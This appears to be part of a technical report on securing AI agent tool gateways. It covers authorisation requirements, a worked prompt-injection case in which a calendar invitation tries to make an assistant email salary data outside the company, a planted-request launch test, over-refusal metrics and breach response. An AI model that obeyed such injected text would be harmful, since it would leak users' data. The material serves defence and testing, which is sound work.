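Aggregation bounds are the least satisfied requirement. None of the ten mechanism families in the review gets more than a partial rating for them. Runtime enforcement is the other main gap. Good mechanisms exist for it, but no standard requires every call to pass through one.

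Role and attribute rules are rated as covering runtime enforcement substantially, explicit delegation partially, and the other requirements not at all. Sandboxes cover runtime enforcement completely, but only for the host's files, network and other resources. A gateway that relied only on these rules and sandboxes would therefore leave five of the seven requirements uncovered.

The ratings are judgements about the published work that Surapani and colleagues reviewed. Two of the researchers rated the mechanisms independently and at first disagreed on nine of 70 ratings. The team recommends that an organisation with one agent and a fixed set of tools start with attributability, runtime enforcement and audit, which is sensible advice for most small gateways.

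#### One refusal, traced from start to finish

The review illustrates the requirements with an invented attack on a calendar assistant:

1. A user asks for a summary of the week's meetings. The assistant gets permission to read that week's calendar and nothing else.
2. It reads the calendar, and the enforcement point allows this.
3. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The system labels the invitation's text as untrusted.
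4. The assistant tries to look up the salary. The enforcement point refuses, because the lookup is outside the task and the idea came from untrusted text.
5. The assistant tries to email the outside address. The enforcement point refuses again, because the user never delegated permission to send email.
6. The enforcement point records the call, the rule, the sources and the result.
7. The user sees the refusal and can confirm it, allow the action once or narrow the permission.

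Both refusals work without anyone recognising the invitation as an attack, but the result depends on where the check is. A check at the email service has only a valid token and an outside recipient to go on, so it must either block all outside email or let this message through. A check in the software that runs the agent can trace what prompted the email, but it misses calls that bypass that software. Surapani and colleagues recommend using both checks.

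An operator can test launches the same way by planting a harmless request to add a tool server in a document that a test agent will read. The test passes if no server starts and the operator can use the log to trace the request to the document.

#### The pre-deployment checklist

The review also contains eight questions to answer before deployment. Each answer needs evidence, such as a policy, part of a log or a test result:

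1. Can the system itself trace every important action to a named person?
2. Can a reviewer read what authority a sub-agent has, and is it narrower than its parent's?
3. After an agent reads untrusted text, does a write, message or payment face a check that reading alone would not pass?
4. Does revoking a task stop calls that are waiting or already running?
5. Does any permission depend on the model describing its own intentions truthfully?
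6. Does each approval request tell a non-expert what authority they are lending?
7. Can a user contest a completed action, with a log good enough to settle the matter?
8. Could two permitted tools together disclose more than the task needs, and does anything limit that?

Surapani and colleagues believe most deployments lack a good answer to questions 5 and 8. They infer this from gaps in the literature and did not survey deployments. The grid provides evidence mainly for question 3, the tests of revoked roles for question 4, and the launch log for questions 1 and 7.

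### Where NIST's and OWASP's guidance stands

NIST has not yet finished a guide to agent authorisation. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper in February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). In it, the centre asks how to identify agents and how to issue, update and revoke their keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses the agency's newer term "super intelligence" (SI). The centre has released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, but it is still inviting comments and planning a draft project description.

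In *Back to the Future*, an August post in a new blog series, NIST asks organisations to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. NIST also warns that a static API key doesn't prove who is calling. Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

Guidance on tokens is further along. On 15 September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting them. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the guidelines advise US agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, including those for API access.

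OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has a top ten for MCP that is still in beta. The seventh entry, on insufficient authentication and authorisation, describes LiteLLM's preview flaw well. The eighth, *MCP08:2025*, covers missing logs. It calls for detailed, unalterable records of tool calls and warns that an unmonitored agent could leak data for weeks before anyone noticed.

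OWASP's 2026 list of security risks for applications built on language models ranks excessive agency third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* describes OWASP's separate list for agents. These lists help an auditor decide what to look for, but someone still has to turn an entry such as "insufficient authorisation" into tests of particular routes.

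### Wrongful refusals, delay and user burden

A gateway that refused every request would pass 75 of the 84 tests. Testers therefore also need to measure the wrongful refusal rate, which is the share of legitimate requests that the gateway refuses. If a tester replays 500 legitimate requests and the gateway refuses 15, the rate is 3%. Surapani and colleagues say studies almost always omit this rate. They want researchers to report it with the number of blocked attacks, using the same tasks for both.

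Delay matters because a session can include hundreds of tool calls. Surapani and colleagues estimate that checking the task, the chain of delegation and the source of each argument may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds per call. At 100 milliseconds each, checks on 200 calls would add 20 seconds. A gateway could use a quick check for familiar, low-risk calls and a fuller one for the rest, but attackers would then try to make dangerous calls look familiar. Launches are rare enough that they should always get the full check.

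User burden includes how many approvals each person handles and how long colleagues wait for an answer. David can read two drafts a week properly, but forty a day would be too many. NIST compares excessive prompts to an attack in which criminals send someone sign-in requests until the person accepts one. An organisation can measure David's attention directly by occasionally adding a harmless test draft that he should reject.

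### Responding to a suspected breach

Suppose Ben finds a process on the gateway that has no entry in the launch log. He first blocks the launch routes and disconnects the gateway from the network, without switching it off. He then copies the memory, disk, logs and list of processes, because restarting or rebuilding the machine could destroy evidence of what the intruder did. After that he stops the unknown programs and cancels any pending launches.

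Ben must also replace every secret the gateway could read, even if he sees no sign of theft. A launch log records that a program started, but not which environment variables it read. A key still works after someone copies it, so he may first learn of the theft from a large model provider bill months later.

The list includes the provider keys, the master key, the database password, the keys issued to users and applications, stored tokens for other services, and any cloud credentials available to the machine. Ben should disable the old secrets immediately and put new ones only on a clean machine, because the intruder could copy any he put on the compromised gateway. He should also ask providers for the old keys' usage records.

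Check Point's narrower advice is to replace provider keys if there is any indication that unauthorised users reached the gateway before the upgrade. That is reasonable for an operator with complete logs, but an operator who kept no launch records can't be reassured by a lack of evidence. Confinement reduces the number of secrets to replace. If the unknown program ran in a worker that held one short-lived token and couldn't reach the gateway, Ben may only have to replace that token.

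NIST, NSA and CISA divide incident management into preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. Their guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they say it may also suit those that deploy them. Their definition of a "control incident" excludes actions that an attacker directed, so it wouldn't cover a program launch caused by prompt injection. The steps are still useful in that case, especially the advice to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work.

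Ben therefore builds a new gateway from a reviewed version and checks each server entry, role and key before restoring it from the old database. He then reruns all 84 tests and a new one for the route the intruder used before reconnecting the gateway.
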